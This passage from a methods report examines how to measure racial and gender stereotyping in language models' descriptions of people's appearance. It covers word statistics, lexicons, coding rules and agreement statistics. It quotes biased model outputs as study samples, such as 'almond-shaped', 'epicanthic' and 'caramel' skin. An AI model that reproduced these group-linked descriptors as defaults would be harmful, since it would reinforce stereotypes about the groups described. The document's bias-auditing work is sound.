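Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find the words that set groups apart. A classifier predicts a speaker's party from the words, but the party is already known, and the open question is how it affects the words. The objection applies equally to personas, since the tester chose the group. It also counts against treating a classifier's weights as a measure of each word's importance. For example, if "almond-shaped" and "epicanthic" always appear together, the classifier may split the weight between them.

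Measuring a classifier's accuracy is still useful, because a classifier can combine many differences that are each too small to be statistically significant. Xu and colleagues found no marked words in the names of products that GPT-4o recommended to Latino customers. Yet their classifiers, each of which separated one marked racial group from the White group, averaged 98% accuracy. The classifiers were also given the model's reasons for recommending each product, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, an empty list of marked words doesn't prove that a model describes two groups alike.

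The second cross-check was *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two sets of word frequencies are. Let *P* be the word frequencies for the marked group, *Q* those for the unmarked group and *M* the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log [*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)]

where each sum runs over every word *w*. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical. Because it is a sum over words, a tester can rank the words by how much each one adds. In the worked example, "almond-shaped" adds about 45 times as much as "tall". The method provides no standard error, so it can rank words but can't show where to stop.

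All three methods picked out many of the same words. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Marked Words and the divergence agreed because similar prompts produced personas with similar vocabulary. The agreement makes it unlikely that the list is a by-product of one formula, but it doesn't show that the words are stereotypes, because all three methods started from the same texts and none measures what a word implies.

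### Stereotype lexicons

A *stereotype lexicon* is a fixed list of words that earlier research tied to a group. Counting how many of these words appear in the descriptions seems easier, because it needs no default group or significance test. Cheng and colleagues tried this with lists of Black and White stereotypes from the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau.

Cheng and colleagues compared the models' personas with texts written by people. The texts came from *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, for which Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White Americans recruited online to describe themselves, then to do so as if they belonged to the other race. White participants' texts contained more generalisations and stereotypes than Black participants' did. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same prompt, and the generated personas had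 a higher percentage of lexicon words than the human texts.

GPT-3.5's White personas, however, contained more words from the *Black* list than its Black personas did, and ChatGPT's personas showed the same reversal. The list includes "tall" and "athletic", which the models used as ordinary compliments. GPT-3.5 described one White man as "generally tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair". The higher scores therefore don't mean that the models stereotyped White people as Black.

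The lexicon also missed a great deal, such as descriptions of a Black woman's hair as "wild and free" or as a "crown" passed down through generations. The generated personas contained none of its hostile words, such as "criminal", "lazy" and "uneducated", while the human writers used a wider range of the list. The finding that the models used more stereotypes than people therefore rests on a seriously flawed measure, and later comparisons with human writers need to be judged separately. Lexicons remain useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a model repeats particular stereotypes that researchers have already documented.

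### Sentiment scores

Sentiment scoring fails for a different reason, which is that the stereotypes aren't expressed in negative words. Cheng and colleagues used VADER, which looks up words in a scored dictionary and rates a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, and none of the top marked words had a negative score.

VADER can detect hostility, since its average score fell to −0.29 when the prompt asked for a person "that you dislike". Neutral prompts produced no hostility to detect, and VADER rated most of the top marked words as close to neutral, with an average of 0.05. The dictionary meaning of a word such as "almond-shaped" is neither good nor bad. Any harm depends on which group the word describes and how often, which a sentiment score doesn't measure.

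### Sorting the words by hand or by model

Marked Words produces a single list that mixes appearance words such as "petite" with other words such as "heritage" and "community". To study appearance, researchers have to pick out the appearance words and sort them into skin, hair, eyes and face, and body size. The original method doesn't include this step, and Cheng and colleagues discussed the appearance words as a group.

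Single words are often ambiguous. "Dark", "rich" and "deep" are all on GPT-4's lists for Black, Middle Eastern and Latine personas. "Dark" could describe skin, hair, eyes or a suit, "rich" a complexion or a cultural heritage, and "deep" an eye colour, a voice or a faith. One GPT-4 persona of a Black woman has "rich, melanin-infused skin" and "deep brown eyes", so both words describe her appearance. In the 2025 lists from Lutz and colleagues, "rich" comes first for Middle Eastern women and "heritage" second, which suggests that "rich" refers to culture, although the list alone isn't enough to be sure.

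The solution is to classify each use of a word in context. Tan and two colleagues did this by hand for their feedback, reading each word in the comments where it appeared and discussing it until they agreed on a category. This takes a few hours for a list of 50 words. Hiding the group from the people sorting the words can make the results more reliable, since someone who knows that a persona is Asian may be quicker to read "golden" as a skin colour.

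A language model can do the tagging when there are thousands of texts. The closest tested example is a program that uses GPT-4.1 to remove clues to race from police reports, including skin colour, hair colour, eye colour and hairstyle. It has to distinguish a "black" person from a "black" object. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) found that only 3.3% of reports still contained an explicit mention of race, a name or a description of skin colour after the program had run. Personas are probably harder, because they use descriptions such as "sun-kissed" that rarely appear in police reports.

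Walia and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.5, to look for missed details, but two models can miss the same ones. They therefore had people label a small random sample and used those labels to correct the estimate. In its simplest form, the correction is a subtraction. Suppose a model finds a description of skin in 62% of 1,000 personas. People check a random sample of 200 and find that 112 describe skin, where the model had counted 124. The model is over-counting by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 56%. The tester should make this correction separately for each group, because a model that over-counts for only one group would create a difference that isn't there.

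Sorting before testing also produces fewer false positives. If a tagger first reduces the text to phrases such as "dark skin" and "dark hair", the tester can run the same formula on those phrases. There may be only 300 of them, so the number expected to pass by chance drops from 50 to 7 or 8.

### Significance and share

A z-score measures how confident a tester can be that a difference exists, not how large or common the difference is. If the tester in the worked example collects ten times as many personas and the rates stay the same, "tall" will appear 300 times against 220. Its z-score will rise from 1.0 to 3.5, making it a marked word even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. For the same reason, readers can't compare the number of marked words in two studies with different sample sizes.

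The share of descriptions that contain a word is closer to what readers encounter. If each of the 40 uses of "almond-shaped" comes from a different persona, the word is in 44% of the Asian personas and none of the White ones. If "tall" also appears only once per persona, its shares are 33% and 24%. Two words with similar z-scores can have very different shares, and a word in 3% of a group's personas is rare even if its z-score is significant. Lutz and colleagues calculated shares for sets of related words, such as the percentage of Black personas that mentioned "resilience", "strength" or similar words. Researchers can do the same for "petite", "slender" and "delicate frame", which a word-by-word test would treat as unrelated.

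Monroe and colleagues concede that their method gives no clear cutoff between words that matter and words that don't. A useful report of a marked descriptor includes its z-score, its share in each group and a few of the sentences it came from, so that readers can judge the word for themselves.

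## Which descriptors recur for which groups

The fullest lists of descriptors for each group still come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 personas, half written by GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and half by GPT-4 in May 2023, so the results are out of date for today's models. Classifiers could tell the groups' descriptions apart with high accuracy.

### Skin, hair, eyes and body in 2023

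The table shows the main appearance words that distinguish each group in GPT-4's personas. Sorting single words by feature takes some guesswork, since "thick" could describe hair, eyebrows or a beard. The table omits "dark", which is ambiguous and appears on the lists for all four marked races.

| Group | Skin | Hair | Eyes and face | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | fair, pale, pinkish | blonde, brunette | blue, green, hazel, freckles | none |
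| Black | ebony, chocolate, melanin-rich | coily, afro, braids, twists | lips, smile | broad |
| Asian | golden, smooth | silky, jet-black | almond-shaped, epicanthic | petite, delicate, frame |
| Middle Eastern | olive, olive-toned | thick | beard, eyebrows | none |
| Latine | caramel, sun-kissed, tan | wavy, thick | none | none (Latina women: curves, curvaceous) |
| Women of all races | caramel | long, waves | eyelashes, lips, cheeks | petite, slender, curvy |
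| Men of all races | tanned | cropped | beard, jawline, stubble | muscular, athletic, tall |

The White list is mostly colours and is the only racial list with unambiguous eye colours. Asian personas stand out by eye shape instead. One descriptor, "epicanthic", refers to a fold of skin over the inner corner of the eye, which few people would mention when describing themselves.

Hair is the most distinctive feature of Black personas. At least 11 of the 53 words on GPT-4's list describe it, including "coily", "textured" and "braids". "Crown" and "gravity" probably do too, since one persona has a "gravity-defying halo" of hair and calls it a crown.

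Words for body size vary more with gender than with race. "Muscular" and "athletic" are on the list for men in general, but neither is on GPT-4's list for any race. Only the Asian list has several words for a small build. Cheng and colleagues published no separate lists for men of any particular race, so their lists can't show whether GPT-4 called Black men "athletic" more often than White men.

GPT-3.5 used much less appearance vocabulary than GPT-4. Of the 19 distinctive words on its list for Black personas, only "curly" clearly describes appearance, and most of the others are words like "community", "justice" and "leader". GPT-4's tighter length limit may explain part of the gap, because its personas often opened by looking in the mirror and had less room to describe anything else. Some appearance words were still distinctive in both models, including "blue", "fair" and "blonde" for White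 personas and "almond-shaped", "petite" and "smooth" for Asian personas.

### Words for women of each group

Cheng and colleagues also made lists for women of each marked race, by comparing their personas with those of White people and of men.

GPT-4's list for personas of Asian women has six appearance words: "petite", "almond-shaped", "delicate", "silky", "frame" and "golden". The list for Latina women has "curves", "curvaceous" and "cascades" (probably of hair), along with "vibrant" and "rhythm". The list for Black women has "ebony" for skin and several words for hair, but none for body size.

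The two comparisons can pick out words that a model uses equally often for White women, so it helps to check each word against the lists for whole races. The Asian list comes from comparing all Asian personas with all White ones, and both sets have the same mix of women, men and nonbinary people. All six of the Asian women's words are also on that list, so GPT-4 can't simply have been using them for women of every race.

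The evidence that "curves" and "curvaceous" are specific to Latinas is weaker. Both words are on the lists for Latinas and for women in general, but neither is on the list for Latine personas as a whole. GPT-4 may have used them nearly as often for White women. But neither word is on the lists for Black, Asian or Middle Eastern women, where they would probably appear if GPT-4 described all women this way. The study doesn't report a direct comparison between Latinas and White women, which would settle the matter.

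"Petite" and "almond-shaped" were significant for Asian women in separate tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. "Curves" and "curvaceous" were significant for Latinas only in GPT-4, although "curves" also helped a classifier recognise GPT-3.5's Latina personas.

The lists for nonbinary people of colour contain few descriptors, because many of the entries are words such as "identity" and "gender". The only clear descriptor on GPT-4's four lists for these groups is "almond-shaped", for Asian nonbinary people.

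### Clothing in Middle Eastern personas

GPT-4's Middle Eastern personas stand out at least as much for their clothing as for their physical features. Of the 70 words on their list, about 20 concern clothing, and ten of these name particular items, such as "hijab", "abaya", "keffiyeh" and "agal" (the cord that holds a keffiyeh in place). Only four words certainly describe the body: "olive", "olive-toned", "eyebrows" and "beard". None of GPT-4's other racial lists includes a garment.

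The imbalance toward clothing is greater for Middle Eastern women. Their list includes "hijab", "abaya", "headscarf", "modest" and "covered". The only word that might describe a physical feature is "long", which could equally describe a dress. Clothing words need to be counted separately, because a tester who counts only words for skin, hair, eyes and body would find little in these personas and might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 barely stereotyped Middle Eastern women.

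### Stories

None of the lists that Cheng and colleagues compiled from their stories has a word for skin, hair, eyes or body. The lists differ in names and places. The Asian list includes "Mei", "Ling", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", the Middle Eastern list includes "Ali", "Hassan", "village" and "desert", and the White list includes "John" and "Megan".

One of the printed stories follows Li Hua, who moves from China to the United States as a girl and becomes a top engineer in New York. The story mentions her determination several times but never describes her looks.

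Descriptors missing from the lists may still have appeared in the stories, because with 30 stories per group, a word had to be far more common in one group's stories to reach significance. Still, their absence from the lists suggests that a user who requests only fiction will see less of the pattern.

### The 2025 lists

Lutz and colleagues published similar lists for the five open models in their 2025 experiment. For each group, they listed the ten most frequent marked words in that group's self-descriptions, combining all models and prompts. The table shows the lists for women.

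| Group | Descriptors | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | dark, petite, long, almond-shaped, bun, golden, delicate | heritage, modern, cultural |
| Black women | none, unless "rich" refers to skin | African, sister, strength, daughter, resilience, resilient, justice, unapologetically, ancestors |
| Hispanic women | none | Latina, vibrant, proud, Spanish, heritage, warm, American, Latin, mujer, mi |
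| Middle Eastern women | none, unless "rich" refers to skin | heritage, faith, traditions, women, warmth, modernity, deeply, independent, tradition |
| White women | blonde, long, wavy, slender, curly, fair, olive, blue | yoga, approachable |

Four of GPT-4's six words for Asian women recur: "petite", "almond-shaped", "golden" and "delicate". The list for Black women is about strength, family and ancestry, and includes none of GPT-4's words for hair. For Hispanic women, "vibrant" recurs, but "curves" and "curvaceous" don't. For Middle Eastern women, words about faith and tradition replace those about clothing.

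The men's lists contain fewer appearance descriptors. "Slender" is the only clear one for Asian men, whose list also includes "martial" and "respect". White men have "blue" and "stubble", and probably "short" and "feet" (as in height). "Strong", on the list for Black men, could refer to build or character.

White women have the most descriptors of any group, with eight out of ten. White is the default race in this study, so these words presumably distinguish White women from men, not from other women. Even so, the list shows that models describe White bodies too, not only those of marked groups. The most frequent marked words for Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern women are mainly about culture and character.

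### Why the lists can't show a change over time

GPT-3.5's list for Black women, from December 2022, already looks much like the 2025 one. Its significant words are "beautiful", "resilient" and "strength", plus "her", "she" and "woman". Two models from one company, tested within six months of each other, differed in whether their lists featured hair or strength. A similar difference between two studies is therefore weak evidence that models shifted from describing Black women's hair to praising their strength between 2023 and 2025.

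No model was in both studies. The 2023 lists come from OpenAI's models and the 2025 ones from other developers' open models.

The prompts differed too. Two of the six used in 2023 had an instruction not to state the person's race and gender, and one of these also had an instruction to convince readers of both. Describing physical features is an obvious way to do that. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts in the top words, so this is less of a worry for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But their ChatGPT lists come entirely from these two prompts, which may be why the list for Asian personas includes "slanted", a word that isn't on either of the other models' lists.

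The 2025 prompts stated that the person lived in the United States, and a third of them gave a surname instead of a race. This could change which marked words are most frequent and how many there are.

The 2023 lists include every significant word, sometimes dozens for a single group, while the 2025 lists stop at ten. "Coily" could therefore be missing from the 2025 list for Black women only because it ranked eleventh.

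Two studies, using different companies' models and very different prompts, have found "petite" and "almond-shaped" in descriptions of Asian women. The differences between the studies strengthen the evidence that these descriptors persisted, but they also make it hard to interpret a descriptor's disappearance. To show that a descriptor has faded, a tester would have to give the same prompts to an old model and a new one, then compare the share of personas that contain it.

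### Models of 2026

No published study seems to have repeated either experiment on the models of 2026. The closest in scale is *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026), which collected 10,000 user profiles from each of 12 models, including GPT-5. The profiles cover name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest, but not appearance. The audit found that newer models weren't consistently less biased and that some biases shrank in one release and returned in a later one, so it would be unsafe to assume that the descriptors of 2023 have faded by themselves.

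*Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (Aizaz and Nguyen, 2026) is the most recent study to ask directly about looks. Aizaz and Nguyen gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short fill-in-the-blank text about meeting a Palestinian or an Israeli. One blank was for "an adjective or two about their physical appearance". Half the prompts mentioned the war in Gaza. They sorted the appearance words from 3,200 responses into nine categories by hand.

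The clearest differences were in how tired, injured or well groomed people looked. Mentioning the war in the prompt increased words such as "exhausted" and "bandaged" for both Israelis and Palestinians, but more for Palestinians. Palestinians were also described as tired more often than Israelis when the prompt didn't mention the war. Words for good grooming, such as "crisp" and "well-kept", became less common when the prompt mentioned the war, and the drop was larger for Palestinians. None of the main findings concerns skin, hair or eyes, so a word list limited to those features would have missed nearly everything the study found.

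Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B as AI companions of a stated race. Each persona filled in a questionnaire on submissive behaviour, scored from 16 to 80. In all three models, Asian male personas scored 5 to 12 points higher than otherwise identical White male personas. Cheng and colleagues connect "petite" and "smooth" with the stereotype of the submissive Asian woman, so the submissiveness those words suggest is evidently still present in newer models. It is unknown whether the words are still present too, because the personas could answer only by choosing ratings.

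### Groups that researchers rarely test

Neither the 2023 study nor the 2025 one has separate results for Indigenous, South Asian, Jewish, Roma or Pacific Islander people.

Some evidence covers Indigenous people, but it concerns dress and activities more than bodies. *Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity* (2023) collected 180 ChatGPT texts that placed an Indigenous or a White person in a field, a store or a subway. Exoticised or other stereotypes appeared in 80% of the Indigenous texts set in the field, 26% of those in the store and 93% of those in the subway. One subway rider is "adorned in bright ceremonial attire" and "stands out among the ordinary commuters". The percentages are rough, since each appears to come from only 30 texts, but stereotypes were more common in the subway, an everyday setting, than in the field.

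Generated stories tend to put Native Americans in the past. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024), over 75% of the 47 stories that mentioned Native Americans treated them as historical objects of study. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) found 19 stories with a Native American in the dominant role. In 18 of them, that character taught someone an antique hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

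The companion study by Claire and colleagues included Indigenous personas and also measured aggression on a scale from 29 to 145. Personas of Indigenous men scored 32.5 points higher than those of White men in Ministral-14B and 10.3 points higher in Qwen 3.5-9B, with no reliable difference in GPT-5-nano. None of these four studies reports which words models use for Indigenous people's skin, hair or build.

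South Asians are usually included in the category "Asian". GPT-4's list for that category includes "India", but "epicanthic" and "jet-black" suggest that its personas, like those of 2025, were mostly East Asian. Models can treat South and East Asians quite differently, and a combined category can hide this. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and had separate categories for Indian and Asian people. In most models, Indian people had the lowest sentiment scores of any group. They also scored among the lowest on words for competence, while Asian people scored at or near the top.

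That study measured attitudes, not descriptors, and there seems to be no equivalent test of how models describe South Asian people's looks. The section on bias in *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025), a survey of work on South Asian languages, covers caste, religion and gender but not appearance.

For Jewish people, the closest evidence is the Israeli half of the study by Aizaz and Nguyen, but it is a poor substitute because many Israelis aren't Jewish and most of the differences concerned war and social class rather than appearance. No published test of physical descriptors seems to exist for Roma or Pacific Islander people. This doesn't mean that models describe these groups fairly, and testers who need to know will have to generate the personas themselves.

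### Skin tone within a group

*Colourism* is the preference for lighter skin among people of the same race or ethnicity. A model could show it by calling light-skinned Black women "radiant" and dark-skinned ones "strong", which a comparison between races would not detect. No published study seems to have tested for it in generated descriptions.

*Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation* (2021) tested BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. For the sentence "A beautiful woman should have … skin", BERT's top prediction was "soft". The researchers then trained separate copies on dialogue from older and newer Bollywood and Hollywood films, and the top prediction of all four became "fair". This shows that a model can learn the ideal of fair skin from its training text, but it is weak evidence about modern chatbots.

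*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Aljedaani and colleagues, 2026) studied skin tone through emoji. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used pictures to examine which facial features vision-language models associate with words such as "attractive" and "criminal". For Gemini 3 Flash, the value for dark or brown skin was 0.72 for "criminal" and 0.57 for "attractive", but the ranges around these values (0.47 to 0.91 and 0.27 to 0.80) overlap too much to show a difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the value was lower for "criminal" (0.45) than for "attractive" (0.55), also with a large overlap.

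A better test of text could follow research on image generators. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measured how light the skin was in images of people from the same racial group, with higher numbers meaning lighter skin. For images of people the study classified as Black, the average was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. A similar test of personas could ask a language model to describe a light-skinned and a dark-skinned woman of the same race, then compare the rest of the two descriptions.

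### Words for fat bodies

The lists that Cheng and colleagues published contain no words for a fat body. Their size words describe people who are small, slim, curvy, tall or muscular. The 2025 top-ten lists also have no word for a fat body, but they include "slender" for both Asian men and White women.

The models may almost never describe anyone as fat, or they may do so equally often for every group. Either would keep such words off a list of marked words. To tell which is true, a tester needs the percentage of all personas, including White ones, that contain "fat", "plus-size", "heavyset" or a similar word.

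The only direct evidence on such words comes from images. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) lists words that models produced for pictures of fat people. They range from "plus-sized" and "body-positive" to "unhealthy" and "lazy", and include "curvaceous" and "voluptuous". So "curvaceous" can be a polite word for a fat woman as well as a sexualised word for a Latina, and a tester who finds it in a persona has to read the rest of the description to tell which meaning applies.

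## Telling plain description from stereotyping and exoticising

A marked word is only a possible stereotype, because a model that describes Black women as having coily hair may be accurate. Someone still has to judge the word in its sentence, preferably by rules that would lead a second person to the same answer.

### Five questions

The five questions below turn the earlier definitions into rules of that kind. They have not been validated, so coders should try them on a few dozen phrases and make the wording more precise before they begin the main coding.

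1. Does the model mention the feature as often for the default group?
2. Is the feature far more uniform than in life? Black women wear their hair straightened, braided, cropped and loose, so a set of personas with nothing but loose coils would be too uniform.
3. Does the wording add praise or mystery? "Brown eyes" doesn't, but "brown eyes that hide a secret" does.
4. Does it liken the feature to food, a gem, an animal or a landscape? "Caramel" and "chocolate" skin are the obvious cases.
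5. Does it connect the feature with ancestry or antiquity?

For the first question the warning sign is a "no", and for the other four it is a "yes".

The first two questions need a whole set of texts, while the last three apply to a single phrase, and both kinds are necessary. A single "caramel" is a cliché that any novelist might write. It becomes evidence about a model when the model repeatedly describes one group's skin in terms of food and not another's. A reasonable rule is to call a phrase exoticising if the answer is yes to question 3 and to either question 4 or 5, and to say that a model exoticises a group only if such phrases are clearly more common for that group than for the default. For "petite", the answer to all three phrase questions would be no, but the word can still be a stereotype if the model uses it for nearly every Asian woman, because it fits a documented belief about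 them.

For question 2, there is often no real-world figure to compare with, so a tester can instead change the situation and see whether the feature changes too. Ghosh and colleagues did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion, requesting 25 images per prompt of people from 16 countries at home, at work, cooking, hiking, buying groceries and playing sports. A program then scored how closely each image resembled a plain portrait of a person from that country, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, 0.74 for the other 13 countries, which included India, Egypt and Mexico, and 0.88 for Papua New Guinea alone.

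A high score means that the picture barely changes with the activity. An American who wore jeans for everything would also score high, so the researchers had to look at the images to see what stayed the same. When they asked for people wearing caps, the images showed Americans in baseball caps but Indigenous Americans still in feathered headgear. A tester could do the same in text by specifying a Black woman with straight, shoulder-length hair. If the model still describes her hair as coiled, the description can't be defended as accurate.

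Question 1 is easy to skip when the words are striking. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, asked GPT-4 for ten words to go with various names, sometimes adding details such as "an African woman in technology" to the prompt. They report that when GPT-4 linked "professional" to African-American names, it often also gave "rhythmic" or "soulful", and that stories about Chinese characters were full of dynasties and dragons.

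This sounds like exoticising, but it is weak evidence of a pattern. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz repeated each experiment only ten times, and they don't report how often these words appeared for the African-American names or any comparison group. With ten answers per group, a word would have to appear in five answers for one group and none for the other for the difference to be statistically significant. They also switch between African women and African-American names, which aren't the same group. Their finding is still a good reason to run a larger test.

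### Three fragments, line by line

The table shows answers to questions 3 to 5 for lines from three GPT-4 personas that Cheng and colleagues printed. "Unclear" means that sensible people could answer differently.

| Line | Praise or mystery? | Food, gem, animal or landscape? | Ancestry or antiquity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman: hair is "a riot of textured coils" | unclear | no | no |
| Hair forms a "gravity-defying halo" | yes | no | no |
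| Hair is "wild and free" | yes | unclear | no |
| Hair is a crown from "generations of strong Black women" | yes | unclear | yes |
| Asian woman: "almond-shaped eyes" convey strength and wisdom | yes | unclear | no |
| Irises hold the "secrets of my ancestry" | yes | no | yes |
| White man: pale skin "sometimes reddens in the sun" | no | no | no |
| Light blue eyes look brighter on sunny days | unclear | no | no |

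The halo isn't exoticising under the rule above, though it is the most conspicuous phrase in the first fragment. It is extravagant praise for hair that stands up and out, but it doesn't make the hair foreign or ancient. The crown is exoticising because the woman has inherited it from a line of Black women and her hair now stands for all of them, and by that point the sentence no longer describes her actual hairstyle.

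The line about the Asian woman's irises also meets the rule, but neither line about the White man does. The one about his skin then mentions sunscreen.

Three fragments are not enough to answer questions 1 and 2, but the published word lists help a little. GPT-4's White list includes hair and eye colours, so mentioning a Black woman's hair is not suspicious in itself. Answering question 1 would require the share of each group's personas that mention hair or eyes, which Cheng and colleagues don't report.

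On question 2, brown irises are close to universal in East Asia, so repeating them is accurate. Eyelids vary more, especially across Asia as a whole, so a model that gives every Asian woman almond-shaped eyes understates the group's variety. The same question applies to the default group. Plenty of White men have brown eyes, so a set of personas that gives nearly all of them blue eyes would also be too uniform, even if every sentence were as plain as the one about sunburn.

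The Asian woman's persona goes on to call her petite frame "unassuming" and says it lets her avoid attention. This links a small body to a quiet temperament, which is the core of the submissive stereotype, but questions 4 and 5 don't cover it. Coders should note any line that links a physical feature to a character trait, however they answer the questions.

### When two coders disagree

Coders may disagree about whether "almond-shaped" is a comparison with food or an ordinary word for a shape, like "heart-shaped", that nobody uses with nuts in mind. A written rule can settle this, for example that a comparison counts only if the sentence would lose something without it. "Wild and free" is harder to settle, because two coders who both know the rule may still read the phrase differently. One may see an animal let loose, and the other may see hair that its owner has stopped straightening.

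The percentage of phrases on which two coders agree is misleading, because some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of phrases on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance given how often each says "yes". Suppose two coders answer question 3 for 100 phrases. Both say "yes" to 40 and both say "no" to 35, so *pₒ* is 0.75. The first coder alone says "yes" to 20, and the second alone to 5. The first therefore says "yes" 60 times and the second 45 times, so *pₑ* is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.49, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.51.

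Kappa can also be low when the coders hardly ever differ. Suppose that on question 4 they both say "yes" to 2 phrases, both say "no" to 92, and disagree on 6, with each coder saying "yes" to 3 of those. They agree on 94% of the phrases, but kappa is only 0.37, because two coders who almost always say "no" would agree on most phrases by chance. Testers should report the raw counts alongside kappa.

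Recent evidence suggests that coders disagree most about whether a stereotype is present at all. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers in each of three languages label the same 496 hateful messages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of coders.

| Judgement | English | Spanish | Italian |
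|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype present | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| How far it generalises | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Kind of trait | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Damo and colleagues call this agreement substantial to good overall. Under a common, stricter rule of thumb, anything below 0.67 is too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. Part of the problem is probably the one in the last example, since 476 of the 496 English messages ended up labelled "stereotype". Still, these coders had training and a pilot round, and compliments are likely to be harder to label than the openly hostile messages they worked with.

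Their definition also makes personas awkward to code. A message contains a stereotype if it assigns an attribute to a group and generalises it beyond one individual. A persona describes only one individual, so most single personas would not be coded as stereotypes. The generalising happens across the set, when the same attribute recurs in descriptions of different women.

### The objection from pride

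People describe their own hair and eyes this way. The Black feminist writer bell hooks published the children's picture book *Happy to Be Nappy* in 1999. A passage quoted in CBS News' *Bell Hooks Lets Her Hair Down* describes hair as "a halo, a crown", the same two images GPT-4 used 24 years later. In *Eyes that Kiss in the Corners*, Ho (2021) describes a Chinese American girl's eyes, which "glow like warm tea" and hold stories of the past. This description gets a "yes" to questions 3, 4 and 5, so the scheme would flag a book that many Asian American parents would be happy to read to their daughters.

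The second part of the objection is that the obvious remedy, never mentioning coiled hair or brown skin, is worse because it would leave many readers to picture someone White. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China as an example of what ignoring race can lead to.

Both parts are right about individual sentences. No list of forbidden words could separate hooks's writing from GPT-4's, and a tester who marks every use of "halo" as an offence is making a mistake.

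The first reply is that the books distribute their imagery more evenly than GPT-4 does. hooks's book praises many ways of wearing hair, and the sentence containing the halo and the crown also lists hair that is smooth, patted down, pulled tight or cut close. Ho's book uses similes for the girl's friends too, including "eyes like sapphire lagoons", which Publishers Weekly quotes in its review. GPT-4, by contrast, mentioned secrets when describing the Asian woman and sunscreen when describing the White man. Its use of the halo and the crown also appears to be part of a pattern, since "gravity" and "crown" are both marked words for Black women. The number of personas containing these images is unknown, and the reply would be stronger with it.

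The second reply is that it matters who is speaking. When hooks praised nappy hair, she was answering "a culture that really loves straight hair", as she told CBS. Ho's narrator calls her own eyes "a revolution" in closing lines quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review. In both cases, the praise argues against a view the author has lived with. A language model that praises the same features has no such experience and is not answering an insult.

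The evidence is mixed on whether models write about Black and Asian people as outsiders would. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models' answers in 2023 with those of people who belonged to a group and of outsiders imitating it. On questions about what it is like to have a given identity, the answers models gave as White personas were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true of nonbinary personas in 16 of 24, but Black and Asian personas showed no consistent pattern. The questions weren't about looks, so the study doesn't settle the matter for physical descriptors. Still, the reply has to rest on the speaker's standing rather than on a claim that the style is recognisably an outsider's.

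The objection is a sound argument against banning particular words, because a Black woman should be able to get a model's help with a poem about her coils. But it doesn't justify a model describing hair as a crown every time someone asks for a description of a Black woman.

### Two views of fair behaviour

Two ideas of what fairness requires underlie this dispute. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, call them invariance, where a system behaves identically for every social group, and adaptation, where its behaviour varies with the group. They asked 491 people in the United States whether suggested replies to messages should change with features such as the sender's name, country and dialect.

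People who wanted adaptation mentioned social norms and cultural differences. Those who wanted invariance worried about false assumptions, or thought that software couldn't adapt well enough to be worth the risk. Respondents were more willing to let replies adapt to writing style than to names. Similar shares answered "always" and "never" when asked about African American English. Lucy and colleagues observe that people may disagree about whether something is a social norm or a stereotype, and the coders have the same problem.

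Most tests favour treating every group the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model blind to group differences could do perfectly well on 32 of them. They built their own benchmarks with 16,000 questions. Differences between groups matter in only half of these, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A good model has to tell the two kinds of question apart, and the researchers found across ten models that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at this.

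They also separate *descriptive* tests, which have factual answers, from *normative* ones, which depend on stated values. Comparing free descriptions of two groups fits neither category, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. They consider these comparisons useful for finding things to investigate but too vague to score.

That criticism applies to Marked Words, and the five questions partly address it. Question 2 is descriptive, since facts about real hair and eyes can answer it. The other four assume that a model should give every group's features the same kind of attention. That is a value judgement which some people may reject, so a tester should state it openly.

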